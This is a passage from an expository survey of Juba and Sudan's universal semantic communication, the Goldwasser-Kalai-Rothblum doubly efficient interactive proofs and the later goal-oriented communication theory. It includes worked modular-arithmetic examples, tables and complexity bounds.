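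3. It repeats the proof many times with fresh coin tosses. If the verifier accepts in most of the runs, the user outputs b and stops.
4. Otherwise it moves on to the next combination of interpreter, time limit and guess.

The sum-check example with 17 field elements shows how the verifier can detect a misunderstanding. For the true sum, 13, the honest first message was 5X + 4. Suppose the user asks for the two coefficients one binary digit at a time, and the server uses 0 for yes and 1 for no. An interpreter that expects the opposite reads 5, or 00101, as 11010, and 4, or 00100, as 11011. These are 26 and 27, which leave remainders 9 and 10 when divided by 17. The verifier receives 9X + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12 instead of 13, and rejects. An interpreter that swaps 0 and 1 delivers 5X + 4, and the proof succeeds.

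A wrong interpreter can waste the user's time but can't make a false claim easier to prove, because soundness holds even when the user misreads the server's messages. If b is the wrong value, the verifier still accepts each run with probability at most 1/3.

Among a huge number of attempts, one false proof could still get through by luck. To limit the number of attempts, the user also runs a brute-force search in parallel and stops as soon as either method gives an answer. Brute force solves any problem in PSPACE within 2^(p(n)) steps, for some polynomial p in the input length n, so the user makes at most that many attempts. Juba and Sudan repeat each proof n + 18p(n) times. By a standard bound on repeated trials, the probability that most of N runs accept a false claim is at most e^(−N/18), which here equals e^(−n/18) × e^(−p(n)). Over 2^(p(n)) attempts, the total probability of error is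 therefore below e^(−n/18), which is about two in a billion for an input of 360 bits.

The brute-force search also guarantees that the user eventually finds an answer on its own if the server is useless. With a helpful server and a long input, the proof normally finishes far earlier than the search.

The order of the attempts matters because the user can't know in advance how long an interpreter needs. Juba and Sudan use a schedule that Leonid Levin devised for search problems in 1973. In phase i, the user tries the first i programs and gives the jth one 2^(i − j) steps. In phase 3, for example, the first three programs get 4, 2 and 1 steps. No program can hold up the others by running forever, and each gets more time with every phase. If a working interpreter needs n^k steps, the user gives it enough time after a number of steps proportional to n^(2k) · p(n).

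This is polynomial in n, but the constant factor can be enormous. Each interpreter in the list gets half as much time as the one before it, and an interpreter 20 bits long may be about the millionth. Juba and Sudan mention a more even schedule in which each additional bit of the interpreter's length multiplies the bound on the running time by 16. The bound still grows exponentially with the length, and they prove, using servers that demand a password, that a universal user can't avoid exponential growth unless PSPACE equals BPP.

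Juba and Sudan say that the user has not necessarily learned the server's language by the end. The interpreter that passes may swap "left" and "right", or may work for this input and fail on the next. But if PSPACE is larger than BPP, a polynomial-time user who can decide a PSPACE-complete problem must be getting help from the server, and they regard this as understanding in a functional sense.

### Why no single time limit works for every server

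The definition of a universal user allows the polynomial that bounds the user's running time to depend on the server. A fixed bound, such as n², that holds with every helpful server would be preferable, but Juba and Sudan show that this is impossible for a PSPACE-complete L, again unless PSPACE equals BPP.

Suppose a user could solve its problem on n-bit inputs in about n² steps with any helpful server. Consider a server that answers a k-bit question only if the user pads it with k⁴ zeros. This server is helpful, since a user who knows about the padding can add it in polynomial time. On an input of 10,000 bits, the user has time to write about 10⁸ bits, which is enough to pad a 100-bit question (100⁴ = 10⁸) but not a much longer one. The user must therefore solve its problem using only the answers to questions of at most about 100 bits.

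But the user could get those answers without the server by applying the same method to each of the shorter questions. A 100-bit question requires only answers to 10-bit questions, and those require answers to questions of about 3 bits, which the user can work out directly. In general, a question of length n turns into at most about n² questions of length √n, each of those turns into at most n questions of length n to the power 1/4, and so on. The exponents 2, 1, 1/2, ... add up to less than 4, so the whole calculation takes about n⁴ steps. The user would therefore decide a PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time without help.

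### Nothing beyond PSPACE

An all-powerful server could answer questions far outside PSPACE, even ones that no computer program can settle, but a universal user can't benefit from those answers. The proof resembles the proof that every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE.

If an L-universal user exists, then L is in PSPACE. Suppose the user needs p(n) steps on average with a helpful server. It then takes more than 6p(n) steps with probability less than 1/6, since otherwise the average would be higher. A server that chooses its messages only to maximize the chance that the user finishes within 6p(n) steps does at least as well, so with that server the user finishes in time with probability above 5/6. By soundness, the user is wrong with probability at most 1/3, so it gives the right answer in time with probability above 5/6 − 1/3 = 1/2. A program with polynomial memory can find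 this answer by searching the tree of possible conversations.

This argument depends on soundness against a server that isn't trying to help. Juba and Sudan prove that dropping soundness doesn't let a user solve harder problems, even if the user is sure of meeting only helpful servers, when the class of possible servers is "semantically closed". Let f be any translation that a program can carry out and undo in polynomial time. If a semantically closed class contains a server A, it also contains every server that responds to the messages f(m₁), ..., f(mₖ) as A responds to m₁, ..., mₖ. Such a server may respond in any way to messages that are not translations under f.

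Suppose L lies outside PSPACE and a user B decides L with every server in such a class of L-helpful servers. By the earlier argument B can't be sound, so some server leads it to a wrong answer on some input x. That server may not belong to the class, but we can build one that does and that misleads B in the same way. Let ℓ be the length of the longest message B sends in the conversation that goes wrong. The new server treats every message of up to ℓ bits as the misleading server would. If a message begins with ℓ + 1 zeros, it ignores those zeros and treats the rest as some helpful server in the class would. A user who adds the zeros gets the same help as from that helpful server, and adding zeros is a translation that is easy to undo, so the new server is L-helpful and belongs to the class. But on input x, B sends only messages of up to ℓ bits, so it still reaches the wrong answer.

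The argument doesn't require the server to be malicious. An office where a trainee guesses at the answers to short letters and an expert answers the long ones would have the same effect on someone who writes only short letters. If the user doesn't know how the server interprets messages, knowing that it is helpful to someone doesn't protect the user from being misled.

The result depends on the word "every", however. The misleading server is built around a single input, and Sudan (2009) warns in the lecture slides *Universal Semantic Communication* that the proof yields only finitely many mistakes, so it does not rule out a user that makes a few errors with each server and is right from then on.

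The two theorems also leave a gap for problems inside PSPACE that are not complete for it. A server that can only tell whether a list of switch conditions has a solution may be unable to prove that there is none, the same difficulty that arises with program checkers for NP-complete problems. Juba and Sudan report that a more refined version of the theorem closes this gap. Universal users exist for exactly those problems that have a "competitive" interactive proof, in which an honest prover needs little more than the ability to answer questions about the problem itself. Sudan gives breaking cryptosystems as an example. If a server can factor large numbers, for instance, the user can check the factors by multiplying them.

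### Servers that only sometimes know the answer

The 2007 draft also considers a server with ordinary computing power that has picked up some "wisdom" over the years. It might have a good method for switch problems that finds a working setting for one in ten lists of conditions and fails on the rest. The problems in this part of the draft belong to a class called MA, which is like NP except that the user may toss coins when checking a certificate.

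The universal user for PSPACE is of little use with such a server, because the server can't be expected to supply an interactive proof. The server also fails on most inputs even for people who speak its language, so a single failure is only weak evidence about the interpreter. When the server finds no certificate, one may still exist. Juba and Sudan therefore don't try to prove "no" answers, and they let the user work through a long series of inputs drawn at random from the same source.

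The interpreter now consists of two translators. f puts an input into the server's language, and g turns the reply into a certificate. The server counts as helpful if there are polynomial-time f and g and a polynomial p such that, after any history, g produces a valid certificate with probability at least 1/p(n). In the example with one list in ten, p(n) would be 10.

The user goes through all combinations of f, g and p and tests each on a batch of inputs. If p is 10, a combination passes when at least one input in twenty yields a certificate. For a server whose behaviour doesn't depend on the past, the batches are large enough that translators with a success rate of one in ten will almost certainly pass, and those with a rate below one in forty will almost certainly fail. Other servers may change their behaviour later, so the user keeps testing the combination it is using and moves on if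 the results get worse.

To do this, the user has to remember only its place in the list and a few counts, which takes a number of bits proportional to log t + log n after t inputs. Juba and Sudan prove that, once the series is long enough, the user has certificates for at least a fraction 1/P(n) of all the inputs so far, for some polynomial P. A wrong translator now leaves some inputs unsolved as well as wasting time. It still can't make the user accept a false "yes", except with the small probability of error allowed in checking a certificate. The search can again be very slow, since a server could encrypt its replies, and the user would then have to break the encryption to find a suitable g.

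If the server is no more powerful than the user, the draft suggests that Alice could set puzzles. She picks a random x, applies a function that is easy to compute but hard to undo, and sends Bob the function and the result. Bob tries to find x and fails. When Alice then reveals x, he can quickly check that she knew a solution. Juba and Sudan propose this as a possible test of intelligence that, unlike Turing's, would not require the candidate to know a human language.

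### "The aliens paper"

Theorists were slow to accept the work. *Semantic Communication, Madhu Sudan* (2009), a blog post about a talk Sudan gave at Harvard, recalls that people often called it "the aliens paper" and that, as the blogger understood it, reviewers rejected it several times. By the time of the talk, Sudan had replaced the aliens in his examples with printers and new devices on the internet. The work was still too theoretical for practical use, but the blogger was struck by how many people outside theory were interested, including the department's computational linguist and its programming-language researchers.

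Goldreich and colleagues record two more specific criticisms. One is that the paper deals only with computational goals, so it does not cover a user who wants a page printed. The criticism is fair, but it concerns the choice of goal more than the method, and they later extended the theory to goals in general.

The other criticism is that the server must be able to solve PSPACE-complete problems. Sudan's own list of objections includes the question "Who wants to talk to a PSPACE-complete server?" Such a server could play perfect Hex on a board of any size, and nobody knows how to build one that does this in a reasonable time. In their follow-up paper, *Universal Semantic Communication II* (2008), Juba and Sudan concede that the assumption seems unrealistic.

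A remedy was already available in work by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum on proofs for computations that an ordinary server can carry out. The STOC 2008 programme lists their talk on 18 May, directly before Juba and Sudan's. In the follow-up, Juba and Sudan replaced the proofs for PSPACE with those of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The result is a universal user for a weak device, such as a handheld computer, whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input length. This user can delegate any polynomial-time computation to a server whose language it doesn't know, as long as some equally weak device could already use that server. In his 2013 survey *Compatibility among Diversity*, Juba describes the original goal in similarly practical terms, as outsourcing a computation to a cloud service and getting a proof back with the result.

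## Proofs that an ordinary server can afford: Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008

Juba and Sudan took the proofs for their follow-up from Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles* (2008). Muggles are the people without magic in J. K. Rowling's novels. In earlier interactive proofs, the honest server was a Merlin, allowed to do calculations that no real machine could finish. Goldwasser and colleagues required the honest server to run in polynomial time, but they still required soundness against a cheating server with unlimited computing power.

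They admit that limiting the server to polynomial time looks odd at first, because theorists usually give the user polynomial time too, and the user could then do the whole computation alone. They therefore limited the user to nearly linear time, meaning the input length n times a fixed power of log n, which is not much more than it takes to read the input. A proof that meets both limits is called doubly efficient.

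Their main example was volunteer computing. Projects such as SETI@home, which searches radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, split a job into pieces and send them to strangers' computers. A malicious volunteer can falsely report that a recording contains no signal or, in a project that searches for primes, that a range of numbers contains none of the kind sought. The usual precaution was to give each piece to several volunteers and assume that most of them answered correctly. One volunteer would be enough if it could prove its answer, but the proofs behind IP = PSPACE took far too much computation for an ordinary computer to produce.

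### The theorem

The theorem is about circuits, which are networks of gates that each add or multiply two earlier values. A circuit's size S is the number of gates. If the gates are arranged in layers, each using only values from the one before, the depth d is the number of layers. All the gates in a layer can work at the same time, so S measures the total work and d measures how long the computation would take with unlimited processors.

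The circuit must also be uniform, which means that a program with memory proportional to log S can write it out. Roughly speaking, the wiring has to follow a short rule. For such circuits with n inputs, the full version of the paper, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) posted under the same title, gives an interactive proof with these costs:

- The honest server takes poly(S) steps, a fixed power of S.
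- The user takes n · poly(d, log S) steps and needs memory proportional to log S.
- The two exchange d · polylog(S) bits, where polylog(S) is a fixed power of log S.

The user always accepts a true claim and accepts a false one with probability at most 1/2, and repeating the protocol reduces that probability. The conference version has a sharper bound on the user's time, (n + d) · polylog(S), in which the depth d is added to the input length n rather than multiplied by it.

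As an example of the gain, suppose a circuit has a million inputs and a trillion gates, and the logarithmic factor is (log₂ S)², or about 1,600. The true factor depends on the details of the protocol, but the pattern is the same.

| Depth d | User's steps, (n + d) × 1,600 | Bits exchanged, d × 1,600 | User's steps as a share of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 billion | 160,000 | 0.16% |
| 1 million | 3.2 billion | 1.6 billion | 0.32% |
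| 100 million | 162 billion | 160 billion | 16% |
| 1 billion | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 160% |

Up to a depth of about a million, most of the user's work is reading the input. At a depth of a billion, checking takes longer than computing. Checking also saves no work when a computation is hardly longer than its input. Adding up a million numbers takes about a million steps, but by the same formula, checking the sum would take 400 million.

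Many useful computations are large but shallow. Multiplying two 1,000×1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes about two billion gates but only eleven layers, one for all the products and ten to add them up in pairs.

### Why the user can't just follow the wires

A user could ask the server for the two values that feed the output gate and check that they give the claimed output. If they do but the output is false, at least one of the two values must be false. The user could then ask for the values that feed each of them, and so on down to the inputs. Jin (2024), in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*, points out that this catches every lie but that the number of questions grows exponentially with the circuit's depth.

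The user could save work by picking one of the two values at random and following only that one. But a server can lie about a single gate in each layer, and the user then catches the lie only by picking the false value every time. Kalai (2025) explains in *Lecture 21* that the probability of this is only 2 to the power −d, or about one in a million with 20 layers.

The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, also works from the output down to the inputs. It avoids the guessing by encoding each layer with an error-correcting code, so that checking a random point will almost always expose even one false gate value.

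The encoding numbers the gates of each layer in binary. A layer of 2ᵐ gates needs m binary digits, so its values form a function of m variables that are each 0 or 1. Exactly one polynomial over a finite field F has degree at most 1 in each variable and takes these values. The polynomial for layer i is Vᵢ, where layer 0 is the output and layer d the inputs. Vᵢ also has values at points whose coordinates are other elements of F. If two sets of values for a layer differ in even one gate, their polynomials agree on at most a fraction m/|F| of all points.

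### From one layer to the next

A gate's value depends on two gates in the next layer down. Let addᵢ(p, a, b) be 1 if gate p of layer i adds gates a and b of layer i + 1, and 0 otherwise, and let multᵢ do the same for multiplication. Extend both to polynomials. Then for any point z,

Vᵢ(z) = Σ χ(z, p) · [addᵢ(p, a, b) · (Vᵢ₊₁(a) + Vᵢ₊₁(b)) + multᵢ(p, a, b) · Vᵢ₊₁(a) · Vᵢ₊₁(b)],

where the sum runs over all gate numbers p, a and b. The factor χ(z, p) is the weight of gate p at the point z. For one binary digit it is 1 − z − p + 2zp, and for several digits it is the product of these.

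The server starts with a claim about the output, which is a value of V₀. For each layer, the two proceed as follows:

1. They have a claim Vᵢ(z) = v. They run the sum-check protocol on the formula above, which leaves the user needing the value of one term at random points p, a and b.
2. The user can work out χ, addᵢ and multᵢ there, but not Vᵢ₊₁(a) and Vᵢ₊₁(b). The server sends these two values, and the user checks that they fit the result of the sum-check.
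3. To merge the two claims into one, they draw the line γ(t) = (1 − t)a + tb, which passes through a at t = 0 and through b at t = 1. The server sends the polynomial f(t) = Vᵢ₊₁(γ(t)), which has degree at most m.
4. The user checks that f(0) and f(1) match the two values, and picks a random t. The new claim is Vᵢ₊₁(γ(t)) = f(t).

At the input layer, the user computes the final value without help. Without merging, the number of claims would double with each layer, as in the first naive method. Kalai's lecture notes use a variant that keeps two claims throughout. The user runs a sum-check for each claim with the same random choices, so two claims about one layer become two claims about the next.

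### A circuit with three gates

Suppose a circuit has the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. Two gates compute the products 1 × 2 = 2 and 3 × 4 = 12, and a third adds them to get 14. With arithmetic modulo 17, the polynomial V₁(X) = 2 + 10X encodes the products, because it equals 2 at X = 0 and 12 at X = 1. The polynomial V₂(X, Y) = 1 + 2X + Y encodes the inputs.

The long formula simplifies here because the wiring is so regular. The output is V₁(0) + V₁(1), and V₁(z) is the sum of χ(z, p) · V₂(p, 0) · V₂(p, 1) over p = 0 and p = 1. The table compares an honest server with one that claims the output is 15. The user's random challenges are 5, 3 and 4.

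| Step | Honest server | Server that claims 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Message about the products | 2 + 10X | 2 + 11X |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 12 = 14 | 2 + 13 = 15 |
| Its value at challenge 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Message about pairs of inputs | 9 + 11X + 4X² + 2X³ | 9 + 16X + 4X² + 2X³ |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 9 + 9 = 1 | 9 + 14 = 6 |
| Its value at challenge 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Stated values of V₂(3, 0) and V₂(3, 1) | 7 and 8 | 7 and 12 |
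| Their product times χ(5, 3) = 6 | 13 | 11 |
| Message for merging the two | 7 + t | 7 + 5t |
| Its value at challenge 4 | 11 | 10 |
| The user's own value of V₂(3, 4) | 11, so the user accepts | 11, so the user rejects |

The dishonest server passes every test until the user checks its claim against the inputs. By the same reasoning as for sum-check, at most one challenge would have let it escape detection after the first message, three after the second and one after the third. Its chance of escaping is therefore at most 5/17, or about 29%. With a prime near 2^61, the bound would be about 2 in 10^18.

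For large circuits, Goldwasser and colleagues bound the chance that the user accepts a false claim in the same way. Let δ be the highest degree of the wiring polynomials in any variable. In each layer, the sum-check has 3m variables of degree at most 2δ, so it misses a false claim with probability at most 6mδ/|F|, and the merging adds at most mδ/|F|. Over d layers, the total is at most 7mdδ/|F|. With a depth of 100, m = 40, δ = 1 and the same prime, this is about one in 10^14.

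In such a small example, the first message reveals both products. But for a layer of a million gates, where m is 20, the sum-check has 60 messages with three coefficients each and the merging polynomial has 21, so the user receives about 200 numbers. The user never sees the million gate values and doesn't need to, because every gate contributes to the value at a random point. In the example, V₁(5) is 13 × 2 + 5 × 12, so an error in either product would change it.

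The server also doesn't have to fix a record of the computation in advance, as it did in the method that Babai and colleagues proposed in 1991. It has to justify each value it gives by values one layer down, until it reaches the inputs, which the user already has. Between layers, the user needs to remember only which layer comes next, the current point and the claimed value there. The server also saves work by proving one layer at a time, whereas the earlier proofs turned the entire computation into a single algebraic expression.

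### Circuits the user never reads

In step 2, the user has to evaluate the wiring polynomials at a random point. Reading a list of all the wires in a trillion-gate circuit would take as long as running the computation, so the theorem requires uniform circuits.

Goldwasser and colleagues first treat computations that need only logarithmic memory. They build circuits for these with wiring simple enough that the user can evaluate the wiring polynomials in polylogarithmic time. For other uniform circuits, the user asks the server for the values of these polynomials. The server can prove the values correct with the protocol for logarithmic-memory computations, because the program that writes out the circuit needs only logarithmic memory. Jin notes that no one knows how to do this for circuits that only a general polynomial-time program can write out.

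If the wiring follows no short rule, the user can evaluate the wiring polynomials before the input arrives. The points where it needs their values depend only on its own coin tosses, so it can choose the points early, read the whole circuit once, and store the values. This preparation takes poly(S) steps, and the stored values work for only one proof, because a server that has learned the points could use them to cheat in the next one.

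Every problem in P has uniform circuits of polynomial size, but if those circuits are deep, the user may save no time. The user still needs only logarithmic memory, and this result settled an open question about how much a user with so little memory can verify when its coin tosses are public. Juba and Sudan's universal user for handheld computers needs this kind of proof.

### The cost of depth

The server must commit to an answer about one layer before the user draws the random point for the next, so the user can't check all the layers at once. The number of rounds therefore grows with the depth. With 100 layers and m = 40, there are about 12,000 rounds. If each round takes a twentieth of a second over a network, the proof takes ten minutes even if both machines compute instantly.

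A program that simulates the weather in a billion time steps, each starting from the result of the last, has at least a billion layers when written out directly. A standard trick reduces the number of layers by using a table of every possible state of the program's memory, which records which state follows which in one step. Squaring this table, as a matrix, gives the state reached after two steps, squaring it again gives four, and thirty squarings cover a billion. But a program with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states. With 20 bits the table has about a million rows, but with 100 bits it has about 10^30, too many for any server to fill in.

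Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2016), in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*, showed how to check without this table long computations that use moderate memory. Their basic idea is to cut the computation into pieces. In a simple version that Rothblum (2026) describes in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions*, the server sends the state of the memory at the halfway point, and the user tosses a coin to decide which half to examine. They repeat this until a single step is left. The server does hardly any extra work, but if it cheats in one step out of T, the user finds that step with probability only 1/T.

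Reingold and colleagues cut the computation into k pieces and check them all together, with much less work than k separate proofs would take. A dishonest server needs only one false piece, which a small sample could miss, so the user asks the same random questions in the proofs of all k pieces, and the server replies with checksums, which are short summaries of its k answers. The proofs must be "unambiguous", meaning that at each point only one answer can lead to acceptance, even when the claim is true. Further checks then spread the error from the one false piece until many pieces are wrong, so a small sample will almost certainly include one of them. Reingold and colleagues repeat this process to build proofs for longer and longer computations.

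In the revised paper, Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2020) state the result for computations that take polynomial time and M bits of memory. For an input of n bits and any constant δ between 0 and 1, the honest server runs in polynomial time, the user takes nearly linear time plus poly(M) · n^δ, and the number of rounds is constant. Goldreich (2017), in *Overview of the doubly-efficient interactive proof systems of RRR*, says the user's time stays nearly linear for computations that use up to n^0.499 bits of memory. For an input of a million bits, that is just under 1,000 bits of memory, while the table of states would need about 2^1,000 rows. The number of rounds can be large, however, because it grows at least exponentially as δ shrinks.

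### New results in 2025 and 2026

The same method can handle computations that take longer than polynomial time. Suppose the computation takes T steps and uses polynomial memory, the user has polynomial time, and the server has time polynomial in T. The 2016 method then works for T up to n to the power (log n)^δ, for some constant δ well below 1/2. Nobody improved on this until 2025, when *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*, by Berger, Goyal and colleagues, raised the exponent to the order of √(log n / log log n).

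*Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, June 2026) raised it to the order of log n with a simpler protocol. The k computations form a table, with each row listing one computation's intermediate states, and the server sends checksums of the columns. Suppose one of the k claims is false. If every table with those checksums differs from the true table in many rows, the user can expose the server by sampling rows. Otherwise, exactly one table close to the true one has those checksums. That table must contain a false step between two neighbouring states, and running the same protocol on the shorter stretches between neighbouring states produces a condition that the table fails. Then no table close to the true one satisfies both the checksums and the condition, so sampling rows again exposes the server.

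Rothblum independently reached the same bound on the user's work, which grows with the memory and with 2 to a power of the order of √(log T). Ideally it would grow only with a power of log T, as in the simple halving protocol. Rothblum achieves this by assuming that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. But his proof is an argument, meaning that it is sound only against servers with limited computing power. No one has yet found a proof with this slower growth that is sound against every server and that an honest server has the computing power to produce.

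### The two papers of May 2008

Goldwasser and colleagues and Juba and Sudan both rely on interactive proofs to protect a weak user from a strong server, but they take different things for granted:

| | Juba and Sudan | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shared in advance | Only how to take turns sending bits | The whole protocol, the field and a description of the circuit |
| Server that can help | Any helpful server for a PSPACE-complete problem | An ordinary machine that follows the protocol |
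| User's time | Polynomial, with no single bound for all servers | Nearly linear for shallow circuits |
| What the user gains | Answers it probably could not compute | Time, on answers it could compute |

Goldwasser and colleagues reduce the computation required, but they assume that the user and server already share a language. Juba and Sudan don't assume this, and they focus little on computation. If a server has the right answer but numbers the circuit's gates in a different order from the user, the GKR protocol will normally end in rejection, so the user isn't deceived but gets no help. Juba and Sudan's user would then try another interpreter.

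Their follow-up combines the two approaches, but the user still has to search for an interpreter. In the example with a million inputs and a trillion gates, a user that knows the server's language can check the result with 0.16% of the work needed to compute it. But if the right interpreter is the millionth on the user's list, sending the million inputs once for each interpreter takes a trillion steps, as many as the computation itself. This is true even if every wrong interpreter fails at the server's first message.

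## A general theory of goals, helpful servers and sensing, 2009 to 2012

Juba and Sudan's first paper was criticized for its narrow choice of goal and its implausibly powerful server. They answered both criticisms in a more general theory, developed with Oded Goldreich. In *Brief Announcement*, a two-page summary of the theory, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) point out that printing is not delegated computation in any reasonable sense. The full theory first circulated in 2009, and the journal version appeared in April 2012.

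Generalizing the earlier work required defining a goal without fixing a language. Juba and Sudan had already concluded in their follow-up paper that a goal should concern the user's environment. It can't be a condition on the user's internal state, because the user may change its whole way of working while it looks for a way to communicate. It also can't be a condition on the messages between user and server, because the same bits can mean different things to different servers. But the follow-up paper treated the server as part of the environment and needed two definitions: a "meta-goal" for what the user wants, and a "syntactic goal" for what the user can check. The new theory separates the server from the rest of the environment, which becomes a third party called the world and stays the same whichever server the user meets.

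### User, server and world

The model works in rounds. In each round, the user, the server and the world each send a message, which may be empty, to the other two, who read it in the next round. A party's strategy is the rule it follows. The user's strategy, for example, has this form:

(current state, message from the server, message from the world) → (new state, message to the server, message to the world)

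The state is everything the party remembers. A strategy may toss coins, in which case the same inputs can lead to different outputs.

The user and server talk in a language that one of them may not understand. Messages to and from the world represent actions and observations. When somebody prints a letter, the letter is a message from the world to the user, because it comes from another program or person. The printed page is a message to the world from the printer, which is the server.

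Some of the world's behaviour may be random with known probabilities, like a coin toss, but nobody can assign a probability to every letter that somebody might want to print. Goldreich and colleagues therefore define the world's "non-deterministic strategy" as a set of randomized strategies. Any of them may be the real one, so the user has to succeed with all of them. For printing, the set contains one strategy for every possible sequence of letters.

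A goal is a pair (W, R), where W is the world's non-deterministic strategy and R is a referee, a function that maps the sequence of the world's states to 1 for success or 0 for failure. The referee doesn't take the states of the user and server as input, but this doesn't restrict which goals can be defined, because either of them can report to the world. For example, a user that consults an online forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella sends its decision to the world, where the referee can compare it with the weather.

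Goldreich and colleagues propose, as a thesis rather than a theorem, that every goal of communication fits this form. Some goals have to be rephrased because the referee's verdict is only yes or no. For example, a user who wants to print as cheaply as possible has to set a price limit.

Some goals of this form cannot be achieved with any server. Suppose the world tosses a coin in each round, shows no one the result, and requires the user to name it. No server can help, because no server receives the result. If the world instead shows each result to the server, and the referee gives the user two rounds to answer, then any server that passes the result on in a form the user understands is good enough.

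### Goals that forgive early mistakes

The referee judges an infinite sequence of states, even for a finite job like printing a letter. Juba (2011), in *Theory of goal-oriented communication in infinite executions*, explains that a model in which the user tries to reach a particular state leaves out users who want to keep communicating effectively over time. Infinite sequences also let the user learn from mistakes, because it can act on a guess about the server and correct the guess later instead of waiting for certainty it may never reach.

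Most of the theory concerns goals that Goldreich and colleagues call compact. For these, a function R′ gives a provisional verdict on each state of the world: 1 for success, 0 for failure, or ⊥ for undecided. The referee counts the whole sequence as a success if both of these conditions hold:

- R′ is 0 only finitely many times.
- R′ never stays at ⊥ forever.

A user that spoils its first thousand pages and prints every later page correctly therefore achieves the goal, while one that keeps spoiling one page in every million doesn't, although many people would prefer it. The theory lets a designer choose a goal that tolerates a small rate of error instead. Compactness also ensures that the probability of success is defined, which it may not be with an arbitrary referee.

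A multi-session goal is a compact goal made up of an endless series of separate jobs, called sessions. R′ stays at ⊥ during each session and outputs a verdict at the end. The world then starts the next session in a way that doesn't depend on what happened in the last one, though the user and server may carry over any information.

In one example, the world picks a secret whole number. In each session the user guesses the number, and the world replies "right" or "wrong". A user that guesses 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually finds the number and can then repeat it forever. If the number is 1,000, this user fails in the first 999 sessions but still achieves the goal. Any fixed limit on failures would be too low for some numbers, so the definition doesn't set one.

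A user U and a server S achieve a goal if, for every strategy in W, the referee's verdict is 1 with probability 1. They achieve it robustly if this is also true from every possible starting state of the user, the server and the world. Robustness matters because somebody else may have used the printer before. It also lets a user switch from a bad strategy to a better one, because the better strategy succeeds from whatever state the bad one left the three parties in.

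These definitions leave out goals that allow only one attempt, such as sending a confidential letter to the right address. In their announcement, Goldreich and colleagues call the goals they study "forgiving", meaning that every finite history, however bad, has a continuation that succeeds.

### Two printers, one of which flips every bit

Suppose a document arrives one bit at a time. In round r, the world sends a bit to the user. The user can send it to the printer in round r + 1, and the printer can put it on paper in round r + 2, when the referee checks whether it is the right bit. Goldreich and colleagues compare two printers. The plain printer prints each bit unchanged, while the flipping printer prints 0 for 1 and 1 for 0. A user who knows which printer it has can use either one, by sending the bits unchanged to the plain printer or flipping them first for the flipping printer. In practice,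 the difference might be that one printer expects PostScript files and the other expects PDF.

Without feedback, no single user strategy achieves the goal with both printers. The user receives nothing from the printer and only the document from the world, so with the same document and coin tosses it sends the same bits to both printers. Whenever the plain printer prints the right bit, the flipping printer prints the wrong one. A user that succeeds with the plain printer gets all but finitely many bits right, so with the flipping printer it gets all but finitely many wrong.

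Now suppose that the world also reports whether each printed bit was right, as a person at the paper tray might. The user starts by sending the bits unchanged and begins to flip them once it reads that a bit was wrong. With the flipping printer, this happens:

| Bit from the world | Bit the user sends | Bit the printer prints | Report the user reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (round 1) | 1 (round 2) | 0 (round 3) | wrong (round 5) |
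| 0 (round 2) | 0 (round 3) | 1 (round 4) | wrong (round 6) |
| 0 (round 3) | 0 (round 4) | 1 (round 5) | wrong (round 7) |
| 1 (round 4) | 0 (round 5) | 1 (round 6) | right (round 8) |
| 1 (round 5) | 0 (round 6) | 1 (round 7) | right (round 9) |

The user changes its strategy in round 5, and every bit it sends from then on comes out right. But in rounds 6 and 7 it still reads reports about bits it sent before the change. If it reacted to these, it would go back to sending the bits unchanged, so it should ignore the reports for two rounds after each change.

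### Sensing, safety and viability

In this example, the user's sensing is simply the latest report from the world. In general, a sensing function is any yes-or-no function of the user's own state that the user can compute. It belongs to a particular user strategy, so a user that changes its strategy may also change how it judges success. Goldreich and colleagues define safety and viability in a weak and a strong version:

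| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | If the goal is not achieved, sensing reports failure infinitely often | If R′ is 0, or stays at ⊥ for too long, sensing reports failure within a limited number of rounds, unless the user achieves the goal after all |
| Viability | Sensing reports failure only finitely many times | Sensing reports no failure after the first B rounds |

From every starting state, the weak conditions must hold with probability 1 and the strong ones with probability at least 2/3. The limits on the number of rounds may grow with the size of the job. Juba calls the first B rounds a "grace period". A grace period of a few rounds is enough for the two printers.

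A user needs both safety and viability. As Juba points out, a sensing function that always reports success is viable but unsafe, and one that always reports failure is safe but not viable. If a user's sensing has both properties with some server, even in the weak version, the user robustly achieves the goal with that server. This is because viability allows only finitely many reports of failure, and safety means that a real failure would have produced infinitely many.

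Goldreich and colleagues first give a stricter version of strong safety, in which sensing must report an early failure even if everything has gone well since. They then drop this requirement because a failure that no longer matters need not be reported, and requiring the report would make sensing harder to design.

Sensing doesn't have to detect every success either. Juba gives the example of a user who directs a warehouse robot by remote control but whose sensors have no view of the delivery point, so the robot may deliver the goods without the user noticing. This is acceptable as long as the user can also do the job in a way that lets them notice the success, for example by first clearing whatever blocks the view or by having a second robot confirm the delivery.

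### Helpful servers and universal users

Juba and Sudan's notions of helpful servers and universal users apply to goals of any kind. A server is helpful if some user strategy robustly achieves the goal with it, even if the server helps only by accident. A universal user for a class of servers robustly achieves the goal with every server in the class.

Both printers are helpful, yet they have no universal user unless the world provides feedback. Goldreich and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, guarded helpfulness. A server is guarded-helpful, relative to a class of servers, if some user strategy has a sensing function that is strongly viable with this server and weakly safe with every server in the class. The strategy works with the right server, and a user who tries it with the wrong one eventually notices.

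Whether a server is guarded-helpful can depend on which other servers the user might meet. Suppose a user relies on a printer's message that a page has come out correctly. This works if every printer the user might meet sends accurate messages. But if one of them reports success after every page, good or bad, the user's sensing is no longer safe. A camera above the paper tray avoids the problem because its signal comes from the world, not from the printer.

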